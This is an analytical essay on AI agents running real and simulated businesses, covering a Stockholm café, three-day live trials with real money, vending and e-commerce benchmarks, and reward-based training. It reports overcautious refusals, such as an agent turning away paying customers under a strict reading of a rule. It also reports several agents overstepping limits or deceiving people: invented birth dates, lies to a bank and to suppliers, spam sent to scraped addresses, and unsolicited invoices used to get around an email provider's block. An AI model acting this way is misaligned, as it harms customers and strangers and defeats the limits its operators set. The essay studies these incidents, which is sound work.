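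The café's bank balance complicates the comparison. A screen on the wall showed that only 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) remained of the original 300,000 (about $28,000). Any sensible manager with so little money would count boxes and refuse to buy a fridge. GPT-5.5 may have been more cautious by habit, or it may have been responding to feedback from the bank balance, which was far less alarming when Gemini started. The evidence for the change is also mostly one barista's impression, and the new model may have had notes about its predecessor's mistakes.

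The 94% fall in the balance is a poor measure of either model's purchasing. The screen showed the change since 15 March, a month before the café opened. The lease also set a deadline for a $13,000 deposit. If the deposit came out of Mona's budget, it accounts for about half of the fall, and the café might get it back.

Ordering too little is harder to learn from than ordering too much, because surplus gloves stay on a shelf but a missed sale, like the refused Irn-Bru order, doesn't appear in the accounts. Suppose a bun costs the café $1 and sells for $4. The café loses $1 on each unsold bun and misses a $3 profit on each one it could have sold but didn't order. Ordering another bun is worthwhile whenever the chance of selling it is above 25%, so a well-run café should expect to throw some away.

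An agent that sees the waste but not the lost sales will order too little, and missing feedback is a good explanation for that error. But the remedy is simple, because the baristas can tell Mona how many people asked for something that had run out. Mona was already asking them about unsold buns and could have asked about this too.

### Fewer than ten purchases a day

The café was still not making a profit in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, Mona's token fees equalled or exceeded the day's revenue. Qahwa World estimated that the café had attracted 50 to 80 customers a day in the spring.

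Sales had already fallen sharply under Gemini, so the cautious new manager did not start the decline. The café took in 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks, which PYMNTS converts to about $4,659, or $333 a day. If sales reached $9,000 after two months, they averaged only about $100 a day over the remaining weeks. Even if the first figure includes the payments for the coffee codes and the pastry name, ordinary sales started at around $240 a day and then fell by more than half.

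Curiosity probably drew the early crowds. People who come to see a café run by an AI may come only once, and the publicity from reports of its mistakes would not last. A missing menu, the season or competition could also have made the decline worse. Nobody ran a similar café nearby with a human manager, so we can't tell from the sales figures how much each cause contributed.

With so few purchases a day, results were also noisier, and Mona would struggle to tell whether a new sandwich had helped. Missing feedback is therefore a more plausible explanation for decisions in November than for the ones Gemini made in April, when the café was busy and the mistakes were obvious.

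Token costs are a further difficulty, because checking every box and asking about every table uses tokens, which the café pays for. At ten purchases a day, a more thorough manager could cost more than its care saves. A cheaper model or a simple reordering program might improve the accounts without improving the agent's judgment.

Andon Labs could have learned more from the switch by reversing it, putting Gemini back in charge for a few weeks with the same budget and instructions. If Gemini had again ordered too many napkins, the change of model would have been the most likely cause of the improvement. If Gemini had also become careful with $1,700 in the bank, the balance on the wall would have explained the improvement.

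## Short live trials: several models given real money for three days

In 2026, two companies compared models by starting them at the same time, with the same money and rules, and giving them about three days each. None made a profit, but they went wrong in very different ways.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Make Me a Million-Bench began on 30 November 2026. Andon Labs gave Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each, and every business started with $1,000. According to Faisal, each business also had an American bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent could create other agents to help.

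The agents chose what to sell, but it had to be something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. They had to deliver it within 24 hours and make refunds easy. They were not allowed to send unsolicited sales messages or get help from humans. The table groups Andon Labs' results by model.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Result of each business | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | $89 |
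| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | $256 |

Fable earned $338 from two orders for funeral programmes and $316 from four reports that builders need for energy-code permits. Its other five sales brought in about $44 in total.

The models also differed in what they were willing to do. Neon did jobs itself that the other two tried to pass to a human, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date. Astra would not accept a website's terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times. It read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, in one case even though a Santa actor was available in time.

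Agents fill in sign-up forms before their first sale, so sales results cannot explain why one model invents a birth date and another refuses to. These differences support the model explanation. At least one model also sent paying customers away, which an agent eager to please would not do, so not every model has that fault.

### When spending nothing wins

An agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten all fifteen businesses. Andon Labs writes that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

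The ranking uses three-day profit as a proxy target, and an agent can do well on it by never starting a business, because a new business usually spends money before it earns any. Suppose it costs $300 to test an idea for three days, and one idea in five works and then earns $50 a day. The agent drops the other four. After three days, the average result is a loss of $300 per idea. Each further day adds an average of $10, so the agent breaks even after another 30 days and is $570 ahead on average by day 90. A contest that stops on day three counts the $300 but none of the later earnings.

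Astra's low spending may therefore have been good judgment about the contest, but its refusals were not good judgment, because a paying customer would have raised the score immediately. Passivity is also not a general trait of OpenAI's models, since GPT-6 Astra, from the same family, leads Andon Labs' simulated vending business with about $15,515.

### What 130 clicks can show

All twelve sales came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people. Could Fable have noticed, while running one of its businesses, that the page was doing badly?

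The calculation resembles the earlier price test, except that the agent compares one set of results with a fixed benchmark. With 5% significance and 80% power, the number of clicks it needs is:

n = (1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.84 × √(0.017 × 0.983))² ÷ (0.04 − 0.017)² ≈ 460

Eleven sales at a 1.7% rate imply about 650 clicks, or 130 for each business if the clicks were evenly spread. From 130 clicks, a page with a 4% rate makes about five sales on average, and a page with a 1.7% rate makes about two. But the better page will make two sales or fewer about one time in ten by chance. Only zero sales would pass the 5% test, and a 1.7% page produces that result only about 11% of the time. A single business therefore had little chance of learning from its sales that its page was weak.

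The five businesses' combined data were enough to show that their conversion rate was below the 4% benchmark. At 4%, 650 clicks should produce 26 sales, and the chance of getting 11 or fewer is below one in a thousand. An agent that could see all five sets of accounts could have worked this out by the third day, but it still would not have known which page to fix. The benchmark may also be too high for a three-day-old website with no reviews, whoever runs it.

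Even without any sales, a seller can work out a more useful figure, the most it can afford to pay for a click. This is the product's price multiplied by the share of clicks that lead to a purchase. The table shows this limit for Fable's products, ignoring the cost of delivering them. The price in the last row is an average because only the combined revenue is known.

| Product | Average sale | Affordable cost per click at 4% | Affordable cost per click at 1.7% |
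|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral programmes | $169 | $6.76 | $2.87 |
| Permit reports | $79 | $3.16 | $1.34 |
| Santa Picked Up and Translated by Tomorrow | about $9 | $0.35 | $0.15 |

Fable's five businesses spent about $1,711 in total, which is their revenue plus their losses. If all of it went on advertising, a click cost $2.64 on average. The true average is lower because some of the money must have gone on other things, and click prices surely differed between products. But if clicks for the two cheapest products cost even a dollar, the ads would have lost money even at the typical human rate. The agent knew its own prices and could see the cost of a click in the advertising account, so it could have worked this out without waiting for sales, although it may have accepted a small loss to find out whether anyone was interested.

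The same figures give some support to Andon Labs' conclusion that models are getting close to running a profitable business. At a 4% rate with the same mix of products, Fable would have earned about $1,640, nearly enough to cover its spending. That leaves out the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs did not publish.

Astra had far less evidence to learn from. It spent $65 per business on ads, enough for about 25 clicks at $2.64 each. Even a good page that turns 4% of clicks into sales would sell nothing from 25 clicks 36% of the time. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a short Chinese news report by 新智元, says that Andon Labs thought Astra's case for doing nothing rested more on pessimism than on data. The pessimism came from the model, but with so few clicks, Astra might not have seen a sale that would correct it.

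### Seven agents and eleven visitors

Three months earlier, agents in a less restricted trial had received almost no feedback from customers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes how the company gave seven models $300 and 72 hours each. Each agent had its own Mac mini, web search, a bank account, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

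The seven agents made 27,053 tool calls and sent 2,797 emails. Their advertisements appeared 76 times, and their websites had 11 real visitors. Nobody bought anything, and the only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. The agents spent about $360 of their $2,100, and running the models cost another $2,800, or $400 each. If computing cost as much for each business in Andon Labs' trial, including it would more than triple their average loss of $183.

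Eleven visits reveal very little about whether a product is any good. Even if every page had converted 4% of its visitors, all seven agents together would have had a 64% chance of making no sale. The agents lacked an audience, and without one they could not get feedback on anything else. Their feedback was poor partly because they failed to reach customers, so poor feedback can't fully explain that failure.

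Tools may have been part of the problem. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier 24-hour trial in which the agent couldn't advertise through Apple or Meta because of login errors, and couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt. Sales reports would not fix an agent's inability to advertise. The agents in Andon Labs' trial had working Google Ads, and Fable alone got about 60 times as many visitors as the seven agents together. The trials also used different models and rules, so we can't tell how much of this difference came from the tools.

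### Waiting, repeating and escalating

Almost every agent in the 72-hour trial chose to sleep for most of its time. Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Sleeping is sensible when a result is on its way, as in the Kubernetes experiment, but an agent whose shop has no visitors has no result to wait for. If Muse was waiting for customers, it treated missing feedback as delayed feedback. It may also have run out of ideas, or slept because the prompt set no penalty for idleness.

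Grok set up a service called ApplyBoost to rewrite job seekers' CVs. It collected about 780 email addresses from threads on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and repeatedly emailed them its offer. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Others replied "STOP" and "stop spamming me".

Grok got clearer feedback than a website with no visitors would provide. If one recipient in 200 had wanted the service, Grok should have made about four sales, with a 2% chance of making none. Spam filters may have caught many of the messages, which weakens the evidence of low demand, but the angry replies showed directly that some recipients objected. If Grok read those replies before sending the next batch, it ignored prompt and explicit feedback. If it left them unread, the fault was in how it used its tools.

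Qwen 3.8 escalated, and the reasoning quoted by Bottleneck Labs shows unusually clearly why. The agent built a service called CodeProbe that checks public software projects for problems. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until it reached its email provider's limit, then bought a subscription to a second provider and sent 113 more messages before that company blocked it too. It then noticed that Stripe automatically emails customers when a business issues an invoice. It sent strangers 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each, totaling $12,350, for work nobody had ordered.

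The agent called this "a legitimate workaround for delivery". It considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, but decided it was acceptable because the recipients had already received a free audit. Grok did the same on a smaller scale, sending $81 in invoices after it reached its email limit. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

Silence from customers may have given Qwen a reason to try something new, but it sent the invoices after its email was blocked, and a block is a fast, clear signal. Qwen understood the block well enough to find a way around it but misread what it meant. When an email provider cuts off a sender, that is evidence that the messages are unwelcome. Qwen treated the block as a technical fault, much as a coding agent treats a failed command. Training on tasks where the right response to an error is to try another route could encourage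 this, which would fit the training version of the feedback explanation. This is a guess, and a model with poor judgment about other people's interests could do the same without such training.

Agents also escalate in tasks unrelated to the market. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an experiment by the testing company Vals AI in which six models, acting as personal assistants, had to get a refund for a train ticket after the 28-day deadline for claims. Grok 4.7 emailed a member of parliament's office 50 times, Gemini lied to a bank, and one assistant told five companies about a relative's illness. The obstacle was a deadline that anyone could look up. A demanding goal with no permitted way to reach it may be enough to cause this behaviour.

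### Six prices in twelve hours

Time pressure is another possible cause, and Bottleneck Labs' earlier trial is the best example. The company put GPT 5.6 Sol, nicknamed Saul, in charge of GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users. It gave the model $350 and 24 hours, and told it to "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

Saul began well. It checked the cash, revenue, users and subscriptions, found parts of the app to improve, and reasoned that its time was better spent finding users. When the usual advertising channels failed, it emailed the founder of a patient support group for irritable bowel syndrome for permission to mention the app on the group's forum. He agreed within hours. A bot check then stopped Saul from posting, so it asked him to post the message instead, and he agreed.

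Later it paid $99.50 for a campaign that would reward 50 testers for buying the app. The number of users is a proxy target that is easy to inflate this way, but it rose only from 61 to 66, and there was still no new revenue. The report's headline gives a loss of $447, but the account fell by exactly the $99.50 spent on testers, so the rest is presumably the cost of running the model.

In the last 12 hours, Saul also changed the price six times. It started with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year, soon cut the price again, and made the app free just before the deadline. Each price lasted about two hours on average, and the app gained five users that day, so Saul could not have based any of these changes on evidence about the previous one. Bottleneck Labs attributes the changes to panic. But Saul's instructions were to pursue growth, with no mention of profit, and a free app probably does attract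 more users, so Saul may have made a bad business decision by following its instructions.

Saul faced the deadline and the lack of customers at the same time, so the trial cannot show which one changed its behaviour. Bottleneck Labs could have tested this by telling one copy of the agent that it had a month, then stopping it after a day. If that copy did not change the price even though just as few people downloaded the app, the deadline would be the more likely cause.

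### Same rules, different feedback

Starting several models together removes some of the doubts about the Stockholm café. The models in each trial began with the same budget, and none inherited an empty account from a predecessor. Muse stayed idle while Qwen sent invoices under the same prompt, and a shortage of customers alone cannot explain that difference.

Only the rules were the same for every agent. Each chose its own product and advertising budget, and so decided how much feedback it would get. Fable bought many clicks and could learn something from them, while Astra bought few. If Fable had then made better decisions, the reason could have been a better model or just more data.

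The samples are also very small. Bottleneck Labs ran each model once, so Qwen's invoices might be typical behaviour or something that would happen in one run out of twenty. With five businesses per model, Andon Labs could detect only large differences. Astra's average loss was $113 smaller than Fable's, but the standard error of that difference is about $88, so chance could easily account for it. Half of Fable's total loss came from the funeral programmes. The $167 gap between Astra and Neon is about three standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance, but it may be mainly because Neon spent more.

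Three days is too short to test whether an agent learns from late results, because most of them would arrive after the trial ended. The accounts exclude any customer who would have come back in January, any refund request in the third week and any slow growth in reputation. The week was also unusual because several of the businesses were aimed at Christmas. A page that sold nothing on 2 December might have sold well on the 20th, or the other way round.

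Running the same business many times would solve much of this. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes a partial solution from Andon Labs, which copies a live business into a simulation as a "digital clone". Researchers could copy Qwen's business at the moment the second email provider blocked it, then run it fifty times with a few paying customers added and fifty times without. If the invoices disappeared only in the runs with sales, the lack of customer response would have been the cause. Because the customers would be simulated, researchers could test how an agent reacts to a sale, but not whether real people would have bought anything.

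## Simulated businesses: delayed results inside a sandbox

A researcher can run a simulated business many times and give every model the same starting money, suppliers, year and feedback rules. If one model then ends the year with ten times as much money as another, the cause is the model, its scaffold or luck. Goods still arrive late, refunds follow the sale by days or weeks, and the agent has to work out what customers want.

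Simulators could also test the feedback explanation directly. The code for two of the simulated shops below is public, and Hu and colleagues (2026) offer another open testbed, EcoGym, which simulates several kinds of economy. Anyone with such code could cut the wait for payment from nine days to one and rerun the simulated year. The comparisons below vary the model or the scaffold but not the delays, so they provide only indirect evidence about feedback.

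### A year with a vending machine

The original Vending-Bench, from early 2025, tested whether a model could keep a simple business going. Each daily task was easy, but a run lasted more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs, but every model had some runs that failed. Some agents misread delivery schedules or forgot their orders, and others entered "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

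The same model had both profitable and failed runs. Sales were noisy and deliveries took days in both, so poor feedback alone can't explain why one run succeeded and the next collapsed. Luck played some part, because a language model wrote the suppliers' replies and no two runs were the same. A full context window, as mentioned earlier, probably didn't trigger the collapses.

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full simulated year and is harder. An agent that does nothing goes bankrupt, although doing nothing would have won the three-day trial with real money. The $2 daily fee uses up the starting $500 in 250 days, and the run ends after the agent misses more than ten payments in a row.

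Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to change the deal after agreeing to it, and even the honest ones start with high prices, so the agent has to bargain or look elsewhere. Deliveries can come late. A supplier the agent has relied on for months can go out of business, so a careful agent keeps a second one in reserve. Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand expensive refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Only the final bank balance counts toward the score, so unsold stock adds nothing.

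The table gives average balances for selected models from three developers, using two Andon Labs sources, its leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Developer | Oldest model shown | Second | Third | Newest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: $7,524 | GPT-5.6 Sol: $9,619 | GPT-6 Astra: $15,515 | GPT-6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: $8,018 | Opus 4.7: $10,937 | Opus 5: $11,182 | Opus 5.5: $9,235 |
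| xAI | Grok 4.3: $35 | Grok 4.5: $3,887 | Grok 4.6: $9,047 | Grok 4.7: $10,537 |

GPT-6 Astra ranked first in September 2026. The feedback rules did not improve between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7, so the rise from $35 to $10,537 supports the model explanation. The newer Opus 5.5 earned about $1,900 less than Opus 5, but that difference is smaller than the $2,094 margin on Opus 5's average, so it may be chance.

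Newer models may have made these gains because they reason better, keep better notes or practised on simulated businesses during training. If practice made the difference, the gains would support the view that agents' poor judgment comes from missing feedback during training. The gains are harder to reconcile with the view that agents can't do well until they get better feedback during the run.

According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get low prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. The agent sees a supplier's price in an email before paying, so part of the top models' advantage comes from a decision with quick, exact feedback. Some models also got low prices by lying to suppliers.

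Even GPT-6 Astra, the leader, seems to miss most of the available profit. Its balance is about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 a year that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, as reported by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The best products and prices could be hard to identify from noisy sales, or agents may not look for them. The gap may also be smaller than it appears, because Andon Labs designed the simulated customers and knows how they behave, while a player has to find out.

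### People and models in the same online shop

Three people who had never run an online shop played the merchant simulation by Shi and colleagues. They saw the same late refunds and bad reviews as the models but earned far more.

The simulation uses 98,843 real product records from 1688, a Chinese wholesale site. The merchant starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can list up to 50 products at once. Sales and changes in a supplier's price or stock show up quickly, but refunds and bad reviews come later and gradually lower the shop's rating, which reduces demand for everything it sells.

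Shi and colleagues ran each of eight models three times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 48 simulated years. The ReAct scaffold offers little beyond the shop's own tools, while Hermes adds memory, planning, code execution and reusable skills. They also ran a simple program with fixed rules. The table gives averages for the people, the program and some of the models.

| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Orders that went wrong | Tool calls |
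|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 9,442 | 12.5% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 15.7% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 9.2% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 10.7% | 7,257 |
| Fixed-rule program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 18.0% | 3,236 |
| Qwen3.7-Max with ReAct | 20,660 | 925 | 16.1% | 815 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ReAct | 6,560 | 450 | 14.4% | 660 |

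The best combination of model and scaffold reached 27.3% of the human players' average, and six of the 16 combinations earned less than the fixed-rule program. The human players had the same feedback during the run, so that feedback can't explain their lead. However, there were only three of them, and they had a lifetime of experience with real consequences, which a supporter of the training version would say the models lacked.

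The people won by selling more, not by handling late results better. About one in eight of their orders went wrong, a higher share than for GPT-5.6 Sol with either scaffold. They also earned less per order than Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes, about 23 yuan compared with 29 after subtracting the starting 3,000 yuan, but they sold almost five times as much. To do that, they had to find popular products, keep their 50 slots full and reinvest their profits, and sales figures gave quick feedback on much of this.

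As their cash grew, the people moved from products that cost them around 43 to 53 yuan to ones that cost 59 to 91 yuan, and they switched to goods in season. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 stayed in a similar price range for most of the year, although they could see their bank balances.

Many models also slowed down. The people acted on every turn, while the models, in their least active 30 days, acted on between 10.6% and 99.4% of turns, depending on the model and scaffold. One Kimi K2.6 agent decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, then did nothing on 355 of its remaining 523 turns. An agent that stops trying new products stops getting information about them, so giving up can cause the lack of feedback that might seem to excuse it. Activity alone isn't enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct made more than 7,000 tool calls but received fewer than 1,000 orders.

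Some agents used late results well. In sample runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced bad orders to a particular product and replaced it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro left the products alone after refunds, and Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product to observe it further. Waiting can be reasonable, because a single refund is weak evidence against a product. If 12% of a normal product's orders go wrong, ten orders will include at least one bad order 72% of the time.

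A mistake by Claude Opus 4.8 fits the feedback explanation better. In one run, the agent came to believe that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones. In this simulation, each product has its own demand, so the removed products' sales disappeared. The agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. It could not tell from its accounts what the other 44 would have sold. But it could see total sales falling, and it could have tested its belief by putting a few products back.

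The scaffold also made a large difference. Averaged across the eight models, net assets were 53.3% higher with Hermes than with ReAct. For Qwen3.7-Max they nearly tripled with the same weights and market, although its three Hermes runs varied widely. Better memory and planning can therefore help a lot without any change in how quickly refunds arrive. But a saved mistake can also persist, as Opus 4.8's theory about weak products did.

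### Paying more for the same goods

*E-Commerce Bench* scores learning separately from earnings because an agent can earn a lot without getting any better over the year. Each agent starts with 100,000 yuan and can run up to four online shops at a time. It buys all its stock by bargaining, and each supplier has a fixed, hidden minimum price for each item. An agent that buys the same item from the same supplier again should aim to pay no more than the lowest price it has already negotiated.

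The learning score is the agent's average overpayment on repeat orders, divided by the average if the same prices had come in random order. Overpayment is the amount above the agent's own best earlier price. Suppose an agent pays 100, 110 and then 120 yuan for the same item. It overpays by 10 yuan on the second order and 20 on the third, an average of 15. If a new lowest price counts as no overpayment, the average over all six orderings is 8.33, so the agent scores 15 ÷ 8.33, or 1.8. Steadily falling prices would score 0, and prices with no trend would score about 1.

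Only two of the 18 models scored below 1 over 8,647 repeat purchases: Qwen3.8-Max-Preview at 0.834 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.918. The median was 1.369. Fifteen models did worse than random order by more than two standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. In one example, a supplier opened at 149.81 yuan for an item and would have gone as low as 101.27. The agent bought near that lowest price several times, then accepted a higher one and never got the old price back.

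This is some of the best evidence against blaming late or noisy results. The agent receives the agreed price as soon as the deal closes, and that price is tied to a specific item and supplier. While any of the stock remains, a tool also shows what the agent paid for it. Most models still failed to use this information the next time they bargained.

Forgetting may be part of the reason. When the context window nears its limit, the scaffold deletes the oldest text, so the agent keeps an old price only if it has saved it in one of its 20 notes. The agents used 2.1% of their tool calls on those notes. But the amount of deleted text does not correspond to the learning scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost nearly 19 context windows of text and was one of the two models that improved, while Claude Opus 4.7 lost about four and scored 1.421. A single deletion can remove an important price, so forgetting remains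 a possible cause for some models.

Some of the overpayment may also have been sensible. A message to suppliers takes 30 minutes of a 600-minute working day. When an agent's business is growing, an hour of bargaining may save less than the agent could earn in that time, especially on a small order. The learning score gives small and large orders the same weight. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most despite a learning score of 1.217, finishing with an average of 1.43 million yuan. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview had the best learning score but came fifth in earnings, with about 416,000 yuan. Alibaba's Qwen team, which developed that model, also helped build the test.

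Poor feedback better explains some of the losses to fraud. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 cheat. Some send defective goods, which customers return days later, and the warehouse mixes these goods with honest suppliers' stock of the same item, so the agent can't tell from a high return rate who sent the bad batch. In 83% of the deals with cheats, the agent bought that item from that supplier at least twice. For 17 of the 18 models, cheats also took a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. The agents did have a tool that traced warehouse stock to its suppliers. Given how little they learned from their own purchase prices, a clearer warning might not have been enough.

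Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Payment delays contributed, mainly by leaving agents short of cash. After an agent ships an order, the platform holds the money for nine days and then keeps it in an online wallet until the agent withdraws it. Two GPT-5.5 agents went bankrupt on day 17, before any sale had paid out. An agent that knows the payment schedule can calculate how much cash it needs to last until the first payout. Across all runs, agents had a negative bank balance on 177 days, and on 66 of those days they could have covered the gap by withdrawing money from the wallet.

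### The profit agents left behind

Accounts don't record missed profits, so researchers have to estimate them. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Business Arena* by writing their own strategies for the simulated market in which they tested AI models. Each agent starts with $80,000 and runs an export shop for 30 simulated days against 60 automated sellers. The researchers' best strategy finished with $436,195, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 15 models, averaged $188,488 over ten runs. The difference of nearly $250,000 is an estimate of the total profit Gemini missed, but it doesn't show which individual offers were involved.

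The winning strategy is a computer program that uses only the information available to the agents. It keeps a running estimate of demand for each product in each country, updates it after every day's sales, and moves money towards whatever is working. The simulation therefore provides enough feedback to achieve more than twice the best model's result. But the people who wrote the program knew how the market worked and had already decided which signals to track, while each agent had to work that out in 30 days.

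Some of the important information was available before the first sale. Using only public evidence about demand, one of the researchers' programs identified the best country for each type of product in 93.3% of cases, compared with 13.3% without that evidence. Slow sales reports therefore cannot explain an agent's failure to use such evidence.

Qwen 3.7 Max invested only 22% of its starting money. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept reinvesting what it earned, so in total it spent 199% of its starting money on stock. An agent with idle cash sees the $200 daily overhead but not the profit it could have made, so missing feedback may keep it too cautious.

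The largest losses, however, came mainly from fines rather than missed profit. Some products need a permit before the shop can sell them in a given country. The minimum fine is $500 for the first sale without a permit and rises by $500 with each further sale, up to $2,500 from the fifth sale onwards. The table compares average losses with average fines for the six weakest models.

| Model | Final net worth | Loss from $80,000 | Fines |
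|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $55,742 | $24,258 | $18,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $52,533 | $27,467 | $22,400 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $47,956 | $32,044 | $25,000 |
| MiniMax M3 | $43,064 | $36,936 | $23,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | $39,196 | $39,650 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | $59,144 | $51,750 |

For five of the six, fines came to at least three quarters of the loss. Obeying the rules would not have saved the full amount of the fines, because permits cost money and take time, and the illegal sales brought in revenue. But fines are very clear feedback, and agents could look up the permit rules before trading. MiniMax M2.5 broke those rules an average of 22.7 times per run. Unless nearly all of those sales went through before the first fine appeared, it kept making the same mistake after being fined.

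MiniMax M2.5 also sold below cost. In one run, it identified that shipping and tariffs differed by country but didn't use this information when setting prices, and gave each product the same price everywhere. As a result, 98 of its 142 orders brought in less than the full cost of supplying the goods.

Quick feedback could have made such pricing look successful. Pan and colleagues compared three pricing rules using programs that otherwise ran the shop identically. Prices close to the purchase cost brought an average of 573 orders, but the shop finished with only $35,697. A very high fixed markup brought 48 orders and left the shop with $93,806. The best rule, which covered all costs and adjusted to competitors and sales, left it with $144,069. As in the earlier price test, judging by order count would have favoured the less profitable price.

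The customer service results offer limited support for the idea that training agents to be helpful makes them bad at business. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of customer inquiries into sales, the highest share, but ended with only $93,946. Gemini converted 57% and earned twice as much. But Claude Fable 5 converted 81% and came third overall with $164,204, so an agent could serve customers well and still make money.

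Agents could also recover from bad decisions when the evidence was plain. On day 19 of one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped its pricing program, sold off the slow products, paused advertising and wrote a new program that protected its margins. The agent did respond to results within the run, but only after a crisis that was visible in its bank account.

All the models faced the same market, and the choice of model accounts for 65% of the variation in final net worth across the 150 runs. The other 35% arose between runs of the same model, which is a reason for caution about the live trials in which each model ran only once.

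### Customers who always turn up

In the vending simulation, the agent doesn't have to attract customers, because a formula produces buyers every day as long as the machine has stock. By contrast, the seven businesses in Bottleneck Labs' live trial had 11 visitors in total. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales in Andon Labs' trial with real money, a few months after GPT-6 Astra had topped the simulation. A good simulated score shows that an agent can serve an existing market, which is only part of running a new business.

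The amount of chance in customers' behaviour also varies. The merchant simulation adds chance to real sales histories. In *E-Commerce Bench*, a fixed formula determines sales, and chance affects only small details, such as whether a fraction of a unit is rounded up or down. Two agents that took the same actions would finish the year with exactly the same amount of money.

Price tests should therefore be much quicker there. The earlier example needed about 24 days at each price, but without random variation one day at each could be almost enough to compare them, provided the season, promotions and everything else that affects demand stayed the same. Yet price changes made up only 0.66% of the agents' tool calls, and nine of the 18 models averaged fewer than three such calls a year. One call can change many prices, and an agent would have to notice how regular its sales are before relying on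 such short tests. Still, noisy results can't explain why these agents ran so few tests.

Even when sales are regular, credit assignment remains hard if several hidden causes combine into one result. For one accessory on a promotion Saturday, the price, season, promotion and other factors implied demand for 128.2 units, but the shop sold nine. The simulation limits how much demand each shop and product category can absorb, and the agent had filled the category with similar goods. An agent that saw only the nine sales might blame the price rather than the crowded category.

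Customers in real shops behave in ways no formula covers, such as the Anthropic employees who ordered tungsten cubes as a joke. The simulations leave out most of the pressure from customers, so they may underestimate how much an agent gives away to please them. Vending-Bench 2 does include refund demands, and most of its suppliers' tricks are based on what Andon Labs saw while running real vending machines.

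A simulation can also go wrong when the agent recognises it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2. The agent recalled from the original paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, which is more than a real shopkeeper knows about how customers decide. But it also suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and thought customers' complaints were test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

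## Training studies: instant rewards, business rewards and misconduct

An agent that bargains weakly in a simulated shop may have had far less practice at bargaining in training than at coding and mathematics. If a lack of business practice causes agents' poor judgment, training them on business tasks should help, and removing that training should hurt. Anthropic has done something close to the second test. The result supports the idea, but the training that made a model better at business also seems to have made it less honest.

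### How a model learns from a score

Training with verifiable rewards repeats a cycle in which the model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in the better attempts more likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two pass the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each attempt's score, so a pass gets a credit of +0.75 and a failure gets −0.25. Every action in an attempt then gets that attempt's credit. Opening the wrong file gets +0.75 if the attempt eventually succeeds, and opening the right file gets −0.25 if a bad edit later makes the attempt fail.

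Over many attempts, these errors average out. Suppose the model opens the right file first in three of the eight attempts, and passes half the time when it does and one time in ten when it doesn't. The overall pass rate is 0.25, so opening the right file gets an average credit of 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25, and opening the wrong one gets 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15. The model gradually learns to start with the right file without being told which file matters. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing.

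Coding suits this method because a developer can restore the same bug in seconds, run eight attempts side by side and score them easily. Passing the tests is also fairly close to what the developer wants. The final answer to a mathematics problem is even easier to check.

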